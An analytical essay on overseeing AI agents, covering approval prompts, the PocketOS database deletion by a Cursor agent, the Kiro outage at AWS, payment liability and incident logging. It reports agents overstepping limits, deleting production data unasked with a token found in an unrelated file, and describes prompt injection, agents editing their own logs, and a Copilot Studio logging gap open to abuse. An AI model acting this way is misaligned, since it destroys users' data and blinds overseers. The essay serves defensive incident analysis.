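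Older human-factors research predicts this kind of decline. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites studies from 1997 and 2012 to support its warning that many confirmations lead people to trust the machine too readily and tune out its alarms. Poor prompts make the decline worse. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line. A manager who sees only an account number can't tell whether it belongs to the supplier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links the call to the agent's earlier steps and shows their combined effect. Someone asked to approve an email to a supplier could then see that the agent had just read the payroll file.

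Some people respond to frequent prompts by switching them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and Giri and Raina report 13.4% for the equivalent setting in Kiro. Prompting too often can therefore leave users less protected than prompting occasionally.

The record of an approval is also limited. The log can show that Maria clicked "Allow" at 14:02, but not whether she read the request. If the harness didn't save the text on her screen, the log can't show what she agreed to either.

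### Asking only about consequential calls

One response to prompt fatigue is to require human approval for far fewer actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do. Software then blocks the clearly dangerous ones and allows the clearly safe ones, and a person decides the rest.

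Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that few tool calls would need a person's approval. Anthropic sampled 998,481 calls made by customers' agents through its developer service and had Claude label them. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so a person asked to approve only irreversible calls would see 8 in every 1,000, whereas Kiro's users saw 158.

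The 73% figure isn't an approval rate, since "in some way" can mean much less than a person reviewing that particular call. Claude labelled each call in isolation, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. They couldn't tell whether some of the actions were real or part of a test. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control makes many mistakes reversible, so a payments department would probably have a higher share of irreversible calls.

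People seem to pay more attention to larger questions. Claude Code's users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic's August figures. Many of those users may simply dislike the plan rather than worry about safety, but the rejections at least show that people read the plans. Progent also offers some support. In the later version of the paper, only 6% of rule updates gave the agent wider permissions and so needed approval. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every such update, no attack succeeded. The experiment assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness, which many users lack.

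Experienced users are moving away from approving each step. Anthropic's autonomy study found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that good oversight depends on being able to step in when it matters. That works when an agent is editing a draft, but it doesn't help once an email has been sent or a blockchain transfer completed, so those calls still need a check beforehand.

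It is hard to decide which calls are consequential. Reversibility and size alone are poor guides, because calls that look harmless individually can add up to a forbidden result. The decision therefore also needs to consider totals across calls and what the agent has already read. If a consequential call is misclassified, it skips the human check without anyone noticing.

Anthropic has made the classifier the usual reviewer. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is sensible given the classifier's error rates.

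### Limits and delays in the receiving system

The receiving system makes the last check, which works even if someone has turned off the harness's prompts. A bank can reject a payment, hold it, or require a second person to release it. A mail service could pause after 50 deletions in a minute, which would have given Yue time to reach her computer.

A delay helps only if somebody learns of the request while it can still be cancelled. Suppose the bank holds every first payment to a new account for 24 hours and sends a warning by email. If only the payment assistant reads that mailbox, the payment will go through after the hold. The firm should have the warning sent to a person who can cancel the payment without using the assistant.

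Limits can also allow wrong payments and block legitimate ones. A cap of £2,000, for example, allows a wrong payment of £1,840 and blocks a legitimate one of £2,100. A lower limit reduces how much money an error can lose, but it causes more interruptions.

The bank's log will normally show a payment that the bank refused or held, along with the credential and the time. The log won't include the calls that validation, a rule, a classifier or a person stopped earlier, because the bank never received them.

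## Why the point of action decides how an incident is explained

When a harmful request gets past every check, each company involved can usually name a check that another company should have had. The companies may agree on what the model wrote but explain the damage differently, because they disagree about why a receiving system accepted the request. This happened after a coding agent deleted a small company's database in April 2026, and after an outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025.

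### How an agent deleted PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its developers used Cursor, a code editor whose built-in AI agent was running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud company, hosted the software and its database.

The deletion happened on Friday, 24 April. The next day the company's founder, Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* on X. According to Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the *staging environment*, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the storage that Railway attaches to a service, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It looked for a credential that would allow the deletion and found a token in a file unrelated to the task.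 PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains.

The agent put the token into a shell command that sent a request to Railway's API, the interface through which other software gives Railway instructions. The core of the request was one line:

```graphql
mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }
```

A *mutation* is a request that changes something rather than only reading it. The identifier belonged to the volume that held PocketOS's live database. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

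Under the stopping test, the point of action came when Railway accepted this request. The mismatch, the plan to delete and the search for a token changed nothing at Railway, so the database would have survived if Cursor had crashed at any of those stages. Once Railway had accepted the request, closing Cursor would not have stopped the deletion.

Crane reports that the volume's backups disappeared with it and that the newest copy he could recover was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

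### Why Railway accepted the request

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab gives Railway's side. He quotes the same command with the same volume identifier, and agrees that the agent found the token on the user's machine. Railway's API ran the deletion immediately, as it would have for any script with a valid token, whereas a customer who deleted a volume in Railway's web dashboard had 48 hours to change their mind. So neither side disputes what the agent requested or what Railway's software did.

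The dispute is over why a token meant for web domains could delete a database. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning that it can do anything, and that Railway gave no warning of this. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access:

| Credential | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything in the account, across all its workspaces |
| Workspace token | One workspace |
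| Project token | One project, or a single environment within it |
| OAuth | Whatever the user has approved for an outside app |

PocketOS had an account token, the broadest kind. Abdelwahab says "the right scope existed" but concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest route gave too much access.

Crane was wrong that all tokens reach everything, but right that none could be limited to one kind of operation. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, found no way to choose individual permissions when creating a project token. Even the narrowest token could do anything within its environment. That still seemed to be true in September 2026, when the Railway customer 0xsikipon complained in *Project Token Can’t Rename Volumes* that project tokens could create and delete volumes but not rename them.

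A project token for the staging environment should not have worked on a production volume. But PocketOS wanted its token for managing domains, which were presumably on the live system, and a token for the live system could also have deleted the live database. A narrower token would have protected PocketOS's other projects but perhaps not this one, so it is generous to say that "the right scope existed".

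### The missing delay

Railway also had to explain why its API deleted the volume immediately. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the agent had called "a legacy endpoint" that lacked the delay Railway applies elsewhere (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). An endpoint is an address to which software sends requests, and "legacy" suggests an old one that Railway had overlooked.

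Railway's staff knew how the API behaved, however. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer trying to repair a database had used the same `volumeDelete` request on the wrong volume. The customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), asks Railway for any snapshot that might restore the data. A Railway employee replied that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, that the API documentation warned of this, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Cooper's first response to Crane, "That 1000% shouldn't be possible", is hard to reconcile with that reply.

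Crane wants APIs to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete alone, such as a text message or an email. The Daily WTF is sceptical, because most cloud providers treat a valid credential as enough evidence that the caller intended the request. Asking for the volume's name would hardly slow an agent down, since the model could supply it. A text message would stop the agent, but it would also stop every automated script that has a good reason to delete volumes.

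Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announces that customers can now undo API deletions for 48 hours, as they already could in the dashboard. The point of action is still Railway's acceptance of the request, but the point of no return now comes two days later. This is a good fix for deletions that somebody notices in time, and PocketOS noticed its deletion within minutes. Abdelwahab's claim that the issue "can't happen moving forward" is too strong, because an agent with the same token can still request a deletion, and if the volume goes offline straight away, the customer still has an outage until someone restores it.

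### Cursor's part in the deletion

Crane also blames Cursor, which advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production systems. Cursor was the harness, so it ran the shell command that sent the request. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab reports whether Cursor showed an approval prompt first, or whether PocketOS had allowed it to run such commands without asking.

The Daily WTF assumes that the PocketOS team had switched the protections off, but gives no evidence. The Cursor documentation it discusses covers outside tools that connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), but the agent used a shell command. This also weakens Crane's warnings about Railway's own MCP server, because the request never went through that server.

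Cursor's settings and its record of the session would show why the deletion command ran. If a prompt appeared and somebody clicked "Allow", a person approved the deletion, perhaps without reading the prompt. If PocketOS had turned prompts off for shell commands, its own configuration allowed the request. If the settings should have blocked the command and Cursor ran it anyway, Crane's complaint against Cursor is right. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

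### The recovery and the press reports

Crane wrote his long post before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered. On Sunday he posted that Railway had recovered it, and Leib quotes him and Cooper as saying that this took 30 minutes once they were in touch. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps off-site backups in case of disasters such as a data centre failure. The deletion had also made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane's claim that the backups were gone turned out to be wrong, but it was reasonable given what he could see and Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

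The outage and the permanent loss of data therefore need separate treatment. The outage hurt businesses, but the data was not permanently lost, because the deletion was still reversible, though only by Railway. The customer in the earlier thread had asked for this kind of recovery and was told that the deletion was permanent. Unless Railway's disaster backups excluded that volume, "permanent" seems to have meant that customers couldn't reverse a deletion themselves.

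Several press reports gave an incomplete or inaccurate account of this sequence. AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces an article that relies on Crane's first post, so it doesn't mention the recovery. The article also dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives 24 April, which fits Crane's own timeline.

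The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports the recovery but says a three-month gap remained in the data. But Abdelwahab writes that the customer has "all their data", and Tom's Hardware describes the restoration as apparently complete. The gap matches the old backup that PocketOS used on the first weekend, so The Deep Dive probably combined two stages of the story. Comparing the restored database with PocketOS's payment records from February to April would show whether any bookings were still missing.

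Leib's article mistakenly calls Cursor "Railway's AI code editor". This puts the agent and the system that accepted its request in the same company, so a reader couldn't tell why Crane and Railway were arguing.

### The Cost Explorer outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's own AI tools had played a part in at least two outages at its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that in mid-December 2025 engineers let the coding agent Kiro change a system that customers used. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report.

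In an unusually sharp public rebuttal, Amazon attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The cause was a misconfigured role, or set of permissions. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

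The two sides contradict each other less than their tone suggests:

| Question | Financial Times's sources | Amazon | Can both be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did Kiro do? | It deleted and recreated an environment | The rebuttal doesn't address this | Yes |
| Why could it do so? | It had the engineer's permissions, and no second person had to approve | A misconfigured role gave the engineer too much access | Yes |
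| Did a person approve the deletion? | Engineers let the agent work "without intervention" | Kiro asks for authorisation by default | Yes, if someone had changed the default |
| Did it matter that the tool was an AI agent? | The outages were "entirely foreseeable" | AI's involvement was "a coincidence" | Hardly |
| Was there a second outage? | Yes, involving another AI tool | Not at AWS | Only if it happened elsewhere in Amazon |

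Amazon called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". An AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. If so, there was a second incident, but the newspaper attributed it to the wrong division.

AWS's systems accepted the deletion because the role permitted it, and, if the Financial Times is right, they received the request because Kiro had proposed the deletion. Both conditions were necessary, but Amazon's phrase "user error, not AI" presents them as alternatives. AWS would have refused the request under a narrower role, and a more cautious plan from Kiro would have avoided the harm that day even with the broad role.

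Amazon has a stronger argument when it says that a misconfigured role could cause the same trouble with any tool or with a manual change. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume destroyed data with a valid request, and the account of that incident mentions no agent. But this shows only that the permission was dangerous whoever used it. Amazon also told reporters it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing whether they are would require comparing how often agents and engineers with the same permissions request destructive changes that turn out to be mistakes.

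After the outage, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Peer review is a natural remedy for excessive permissions, so it is compatible with Amazon's explanation, although The Decoder says it "sits uneasily" with the claim of user error. It does suggest that the fault lay in how AWS organised access rather than in one engineer's carelessness, which makes "user error" an odd description.

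#### The records that would decide the dispute

AWS's audit log should show which role made the deletion, when, and through which operations. Comparing the role's settings on that day with what the team had meant to allow would show whether the role was misconfigured or had been designed too broadly. Neither would show whether anyone had agreed to the deletion.

An investigator would need Kiro's record of the session to decide between Amazon's account and the newspaper's. A prompt that named the environment, and an engineer's click to approve it, would support Amazon. The newspaper's sources would be supported if the record showed that the engineer had authorised a whole class of actions in advance and that Kiro chose the deletion on its own. Amazon's statement about the default setting can't settle the question, because users can change that setting.

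According to the Financial Times, Amazon wrote an internal postmortem but has not released it. Until it does, a neutral description has to report both accounts, as the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) does. However, an automated classification further down the same page lists "AI" as the main cause and files the incident under lack of capability or robustness. Someone counting incidents by cause would count this one as caused by AI without learning that the cause is disputed. The entry also lists Cost Explorer, the service that went down, among the AI systems allegedly responsible.

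### Whether the customer authorised the payment

When an agent makes a payment, the reason the request took effect affects who bears any loss. Under US law, the first question is usually whether the customer authorised the payment. Who bears the loss can depend on the payment method, even when the agent makes the same mistake. The party that took the last step is not always liable. Air Canada, for example, was liable for its chatbot's answer even though Moffatt made the bookings.

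Suppose a customer gives an AI service her bank password and asks it to pay a $90 electricity bill, and it pays $900. *Regulation E*, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that does not benefit the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by a person the consumer gave the means of access to, unless she has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised to make transfers. The official commentary applies the exclusion even when a relative or co-worker exceeds the authority given.

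A law-firm alert on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, takes the same view of AI agents. If the customer gave the agent her credentials to make payments, the law presumes that she authorised the transfer, even if the agent went beyond what she intended. She therefore probably can't recover the extra $810 from the bank as an unauthorised transfer, but she may be able to recover it from the electricity company or the AI service.

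Some cases are harder to classify under Regulation E. It defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, which can include the company that runs an agent. A program on the customer's own laptop is neither, although a court might well treat it as her tool and the transfer as hers. Prompt injection is harder still. If a fraudster tricks a customer out of her password and uses it, the transfer is unauthorised, and she loses at most $50 if she reports it quickly. If the fraudster instead plants an instruction on a web page and the customer's agent makes the transfer, she gave the agent access but the fraudster caused the payment, and Regulation E has no rule written for that situation.

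Under Regulation Z, which covers consumer credit cards, a use of the card is unauthorised only if the person using it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's conduct leads others to believe that person is authorised. According to the Mondaq alert, apparent authority is arguably broad enough to cover an agent acting outside its instructions.

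Cardholders also have a right to dispute a purchase if they didn't accept the goods or the seller didn't deliver them as agreed. If an agent buys the wrong running shoes with a credit card, the customer may therefore be able to reverse the charge even though she authorised the agent to shop. She would have no matching right under Regulation E if the agent paid from her bank account. The merchant usually bears the cost of a successful card dispute. According to the alert, customers who merely dislike an agent's choice have an incentive to present it as a delivery problem.

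### Business payments and contracts between programs

Businesses have less protection. *Article 4A* of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in much the same form, governs commercial payment orders and wire transfers. A bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure, such as a key that must accompany each request. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the order generally binds the customer even if nobody at the firm authorised it.

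Suppose a US firm's payment assistant copies a fraudster's account number from an invoice and sends the payment order with the firm's key. The bank has followed the agreed procedure, so the firm will normally bear the loss. Under Article 4A, a customer can avoid the loss by proving that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who had gained access through its own systems. That exception would probably not help here, because the order came from the firm's own assistant.

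The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act*, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, deals with contracts rather than payments. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means used to initiate an action or respond to electronic records without review by an individual. Two such agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. A shopper therefore can't get out of a purchase just because no human read the order. The Act's official comments treat an electronic agent as its user's tool, so the user is generally responsible for the results.

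The Act lets individuals undo some mistakes they make themselves when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. This would help a shopper who typed 10 instead of 1 on a website that gave no chance to correct the order, but it doesn't obviously help a shopper whose own agent ordered ten. The Act also doesn't cover Article 4A payment orders, so a firm could have a valid contract with a supplier and a separate dispute with its bank over the payment.

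None of these rules settles a dispute between the customer and the company that provides the agent. The Mondaq alert gives the example of a flight booking that meets all the user's stated criteria but leaves only an hour to change planes, clear customs and recheck bags. The user didn't ask for enough time to make the connection because people take that for granted. The alert predicts that courts will decide such cases one by one under general common law, based on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

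### Card-network rules and banks' terms

Card networks have begun to specify those records. According to the Mondaq alert, Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records and transaction-level details. A company that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still claim that the agent exceeded their instructions.

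Proof of what the customer instructed matters because different events can produce the same charge. An October 2026 law-firm article on Mondaq describes three: a customer's agent misreads her instructions, a criminal takes over her agent, or a criminal's agent impersonates hers. The article therefore recommends that companies check whether their contracts give them access to the agent's logs, since the company disputing a charge may not hold them.

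Banks, meanwhile, have been telling customers that they will treat an agent's payments as the customer's own. JPMorgan Chase's new terms took effect on 27 October 2026 and forbid outside services, including AI tools, to use customers' login details, as More reports in *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, said of customers who use such tools, "There's a liability transfer." EURweb's *Major Banks Warn About AI Access to Customer Accounts*, which draws on reporting by Yahoo Finance and Snopes, sets out how the main banks differ:

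| Bank | What it told customers |
|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Don't share login details; the bank may be unable to reverse authorised transactions |
| Bank of America | Don't give credentials to AI tools; you may be responsible for what follows |
| Citi | Don't let outside agents access accounts or make transactions |
| Ally | You are responsible for what AI services you authorise do |
| Wells Fargo | From 24 November, a transaction by an agent you authorised counts as yours |
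| PNC | From December, outside agents may not make transactions unless the bank permits it |
| Citizens | You could be responsible for what agents you authorise do |

A Citi spokesperson confirmed that customers who grant access to outside agents "are responsible for activities conducted through those agents". TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, which quotes the statement, adds that customers face no extra liability when they use Citi's own AI tools. It also says PNC and Citizens mirrored Citi's changes, but EURweb's more detailed list suggests otherwise, since PNC prohibits agent transactions by default while Citizens warns customers about them.

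TechRadar interprets the new terms as making customers liable even if someone hacks their agent, but such terms may not be enforceable. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) notes that these warnings don't automatically override federal consumer protection law, and the Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it. If Regulation E already treats the $900 electricity payment as authorised, a bank's terms add little beyond a clear warning. The terms also can't make a customer pay more than the regulation allows if it treats a payment by a hijacked agent as unauthorised.

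Black Enterprise reports that Target's customer agreement now treats purchases through AI agents as authorised by the customer. This strengthens Target's position against a shopper who says she never approved an order, but it can't remove her statutory right to dispute goods that never arrived.

### Causes before the point of action

An investigator who focuses on the accepted request may overlook why anyone was able to make it. The Daily WTF accuses Crane of a similar oversight. His post calls the deletion a failure by Cursor, Railway and the backup system, and the site adds that PocketOS failed too. The company had left a powerful token in a readable file and had apparently stopped making independent backups three months earlier.

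Ezell and colleagues offer a more systematic way to look for such causes, adapting methods from fields such as aviation, where investigators examine supervision and the airline's practices as well as the pilot's mistake. Their framework sorts the causes of an agent incident into three groups.

*System factors* are developers' choices in training and building the agent, including its training data, standing instructions and harness. They stay the same from one use to the next, so a single fault can cause a class of incidents. *Contextual factors* belong to the particular situation, such as an ambiguous task, a tool with more access than the job needs, or a web page containing a prompt injection. *Cognitive errors* are faults in how the agent handles the task. It may miss an input, misunderstand it, choose a bad course of action, or carry out a good one badly. The paper uses these cognitive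 terms for visible faults in output and doesn't assume that an agent thinks like a person.

Cognitive errors come closest to the incident, but system and contextual factors produce them. Applied to PocketOS, the framework suggests several causes to investigate:

| Type of factor | Possible cause | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Cursor ran a destructive command without stopping it | Cursor's settings and log for the session |
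| System | The agent's standing instructions were the main protection | The full text of those instructions |
| Contextual | A token with account-wide access was within the agent's reach | The file, and Railway's record of the token |
| Contextual | An unclear error message made deletion look like a solution | The text that the harness returned to the model |
| Cognitive | The agent mistook a production volume for a staging one | The transcript, including any reasoning |
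| Cognitive | The agent chose deletion to solve a credential problem | The transcript, including any reasoning |

Several of these are probably true at once. The last two are the hardest to establish because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its output. The "confession" that Crane obtained from the agent afterwards is even weaker evidence.

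The framework addresses the concern about deeper causes, but an explanation still has to consider the point of action. The framework concentrates on why an agent failed, and some of what mattered at PocketOS had no influence on the agent. The lack of a recent independent backup made the outage worse after the deletion, but it didn't make the agent more likely to request a deletion or Railway more likely to accept one. Similarly, Railway's 48-hour delay doesn't improve an agent's judgement, and a more careful model wouldn't limit what the token can do. Sorting the causes by whether they took effect before the request, when it was accepted or afterwards shows what fixing each one would change.

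Separating an agent's request from the system's acceptance of it also shows what an explanation leaves out. Amazon's statement about a misconfigured role explains why AWS accepted the deletion, but not why Kiro proposed it. Cooper's description of a "rogue customer AI" emphasises the agent's behaviour, although he also mentions the token and the missing delay. A headline about an AI that "goes haywire" covers the request but not its acceptance.

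EchoLeak shows the opposite problem. The point of action is clear (the chat window's request for an image), but the deeper cause isn't. Ezell and colleagues conclude from the public record that Copilot's harness failed to catch both the malicious email and the harmful answer. They can't tell whether the model failed to distinguish the attacker's instructions from the user's, or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning. To judge whether Microsoft's repair was adequate, they would also need the company's record of changes to Copilot's defences.

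## What the logs have to record

The PocketOS and Amazon disputes remain partly unresolved because outsiders haven't seen the agents' session records. Showing that a model's output became an action usually requires four records, and different companies often hold them.

### Four records of one action

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model transcript | The model's provider, and the harness's operator if it saves a copy | What text the model received and which calls it produced | That anything ran |
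| Harness's tool log | Whoever runs the harness | Which function ran, what request it sent and what came back | That the receiving system acted, if no reply came back |
| Permissions and approvals | The harness's operator, and whoever issued the credential | What the rules allowed and who clicked "Allow" | That the person read the request, or that the action followed |
| Receiving system's audit log | The bank, mail service, cloud provider or code host | That the system accepted a request, when, and with which credential | Why the model produced the call, or whether a model was involved |

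Suppose the payment for invoice 2217 goes to the wrong account. The bank's log shows which account received the money. If the model's call contains the same account number, the mistake happened before or while the model was writing the call. If the call contains the right number, the harness changed it, and the tool log should show where. An approval record that includes the text of the approval prompt shows which account number was on the manager's screen.

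The transcript has to contain what the harness sent to the model. A harness may keep the full conversation on disk while sending the model a compacted version, so the saved conversation would not have shown whether Summer Yue's instruction was still in the model's input.

The logs must record the permission settings that were in effect when the agent ran. An investigator who opens the settings page a month later sees only the current settings. The harness can preserve the earlier ones by saving a copy of its settings at the start of each session and logging every later change.

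When an agent changes files on its own computer, the harness and the receiving system run on the same machine, so one crash or deletion can destroy both records.

### The fields that join the records

An investigator has to work out which line in the bank's log belongs to which tool call. The call identifier links the transcript to the harness's log, but the bank normally never receives it. The bank assigns its own reference instead. Only the harness handles both values, so its log has to connect them. An invented entry might look like this:

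```json
{
  "call_id": "call_7Qm2",
  "model_version": "example-model-2026-09",
  "tool": "send_payment",
  "tool_version": "3.2",
  "arguments": {
    "payee_account": "EXAMPLE-4471",
    "amount": 1840,
    "currency": "GBP",
    "reference": "Invoice 2217"
  },
  "user": "maria@firm.example",
  "agent": "invoice-agent",
  "credential_id": "key-0093",
  "approval": {
    "decision": "allow",
    "by": "maria@firm.example",
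    "at": "2026-11-09T14:02:11Z"
  },
  "idempotency_key": "invoice-2217-payment-1",
  "sent_at": "2026-11-09T14:02:12Z",
  "reply_at": "2026-11-09T14:02:13Z",
  "result": "accepted",
  "bank_reference": "P-90313"
}
```

The log has to record the exact arguments, because a summary such as "paid the supplier" would hide an extra zero. It also needs the tool's version, because the tool's code may convert or add values, and a developer may have fixed a bug in that code since the call. It needs the model's version because a provider can put a new model behind an old name. The `credential_id` field identifies the key without containing it.

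The harness should save all the available details in this entry before it sends the request, then add the result when the reply arrives. If it writes the entry only after the reply, a crash just after sending leaves a payment with no entry. Writing the details first means that the crash leaves an entry without a result, and the firm can use the idempotency key to ask the bank about the payment.

If a tool call runs a script that pays 200 suppliers, either the script or a program that all its requests pass through has to log each request.

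### What OpenTelemetry leaves out by default

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is the closest thing to a common format. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software reports its activity. A *span* is a timed record of one operation, such as a request to a model or the execution of a tool.

The conventions recommend recording the tool's name and, if available, the call identifier for each tool execution. The tool's arguments and result are "opt-in", as are the model's instructions, input messages and output, so they are recorded only if a developer turns them on. With the default settings, a firm could see that `send_payment` ran at 14:02, took a second and returned no error, but not whom it paid or how much.

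The conventions give reasons for this. The content is often large and sensitive, so recording it can be expensive or conflict with regulations, and a company may not want everyone who monitors its software to read it. For live systems with these concerns, the conventions recommend storing the content separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference to it in the span. That works well for investigations, but only if someone sets it up before anything goes wrong.

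TinyFish criticises the conventions more broadly for recording which software ran but not who authorised it or under what limits. This is fair for the tool span, which has no field for the user, the credential or an approval. Developers can add their own fields, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them.

The format is also still changing. According to a version history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, so a search for the new name alone would miss older entries. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the generative AI conventions now have their own repository, and TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, describes the version there as still in development.

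### One vendor's log and two research lists

Some products record much more by default. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the nine types of event logged by its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in cloud services. Each tool call produces a `ToolStart` event with the arguments and a `ToolEnd` event with the output, and both carry the same `CallId`. A `ToolStart` without a matching `ToolEnd` therefore points to a call that crashed or never returned. Approvals and rejections have their own event type, and a `TraceId` connects all the events that belong to one request.

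Two research papers list what an investigator would want. Ezell and colleagues ask for system documentation, information about the tools, and activity logs from the model and each component of the harness. Pustozerova and colleagues, who collected input from 23 experts, concentrate on attacks. They add every read and write to the agent's memory, messages between agents, and the chain of delegation from whoever started the task. They also separate the autonomy the design allowed from the autonomy the agent exercised, which is the distinction at issue in the Kiro dispute.

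| Joining field | OpenTelemetry tool span | Microsoft | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | Recommended | Yes | Identifiers in general | Not listed |
| Exact arguments | Off by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Off by default | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Model and tool version | Model only, on another span | Model only | Both | Tool only |
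| Credential used | No | Not listed | How the agent gained access | Yes |
| User represented | No | Not listed | Anonymised identifier | Yes, with the delegation chain |
| Approval decision | No | Yes | Not listed | Partly, as autonomy exercised |
| Receiving system's reference | Only within the result | Only within the output | Only within the result | Only within the response |

None of the four lists has a separate field for the receiving system's reference, probably because they are mainly meant to explain what an agent did, while the reference is for proving what happened outside the agent. If a tool returns only "success", a log can include everything on any of these lists and still not identify the payment.

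The list by Pustozerova and colleagues includes the authentication tokens an agent used. Logging the tokens themselves would be a mistake, because anyone who could read the log could then use them. An agent could also find a working token there, as one did in a file at PocketOS. Logging an identifier for each token serves the same purpose without that risk.

### Common gaps

Some systems save only the agent's final answer. If the answer is "I've paid invoice 2217", the log doesn't show whether the agent paid once, paid twice or wrote the sentence without paying.

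Another common gap is that logs record the agent's actions under its user's name, as when the agent works through the user's session. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports that Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report recommends a "distinct, auditable identity" for every agent. Microsoft sells a version of this in Agent 365, which gives each agent a company manages through it a directory entry with named owners and its own sign-in log (Scalzi, 2026, *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR*). The monitoring features may require an extra licence, so some customers might not have them when an incident occurs.

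Clocks can also disagree, a problem Pustozerova and colleagues list among the technical difficulties of reconstructing incidents. Suppose the harness's clock runs 90 seconds fast. Its log shows Maria's approval at 14:02:11, while the bank's log shows the payment at 14:00:43, so the bank appears to have paid before she approved. The harness can prevent this error by saving the bank's timestamp from the reply next to its own. Here it sent the request at 14:02:12 and received the reply, which the bank stamped 14:00:43, at 14:02:13. The harness's clock must therefore be 89 to 90 seconds ahead of the bank's, so the approval came first.

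The most serious gap is that an agent can sometimes edit or delete its own log, as a coding agent running under a developer's account often can. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter logs to hide malicious activity, and that an attacker who knows what a company records can design an attack that leaves no trace in the logs. A partial remedy is for the harness to send each entry immediately to a separate system where it can add entries but not change or delete them. This requires that the agent hold no credential that allows more than adding entries.

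Someone can also switch logging off. In August 2025, the monitoring company Datadog found that Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, wasn't recording four kinds of administrative change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) explains how someone with permission to edit an agent could have removed its login requirement, disabled its conversation log, published the new version and then extracted its data as an anonymous visitor. The audit log would have shown neither the changes nor the conversation.

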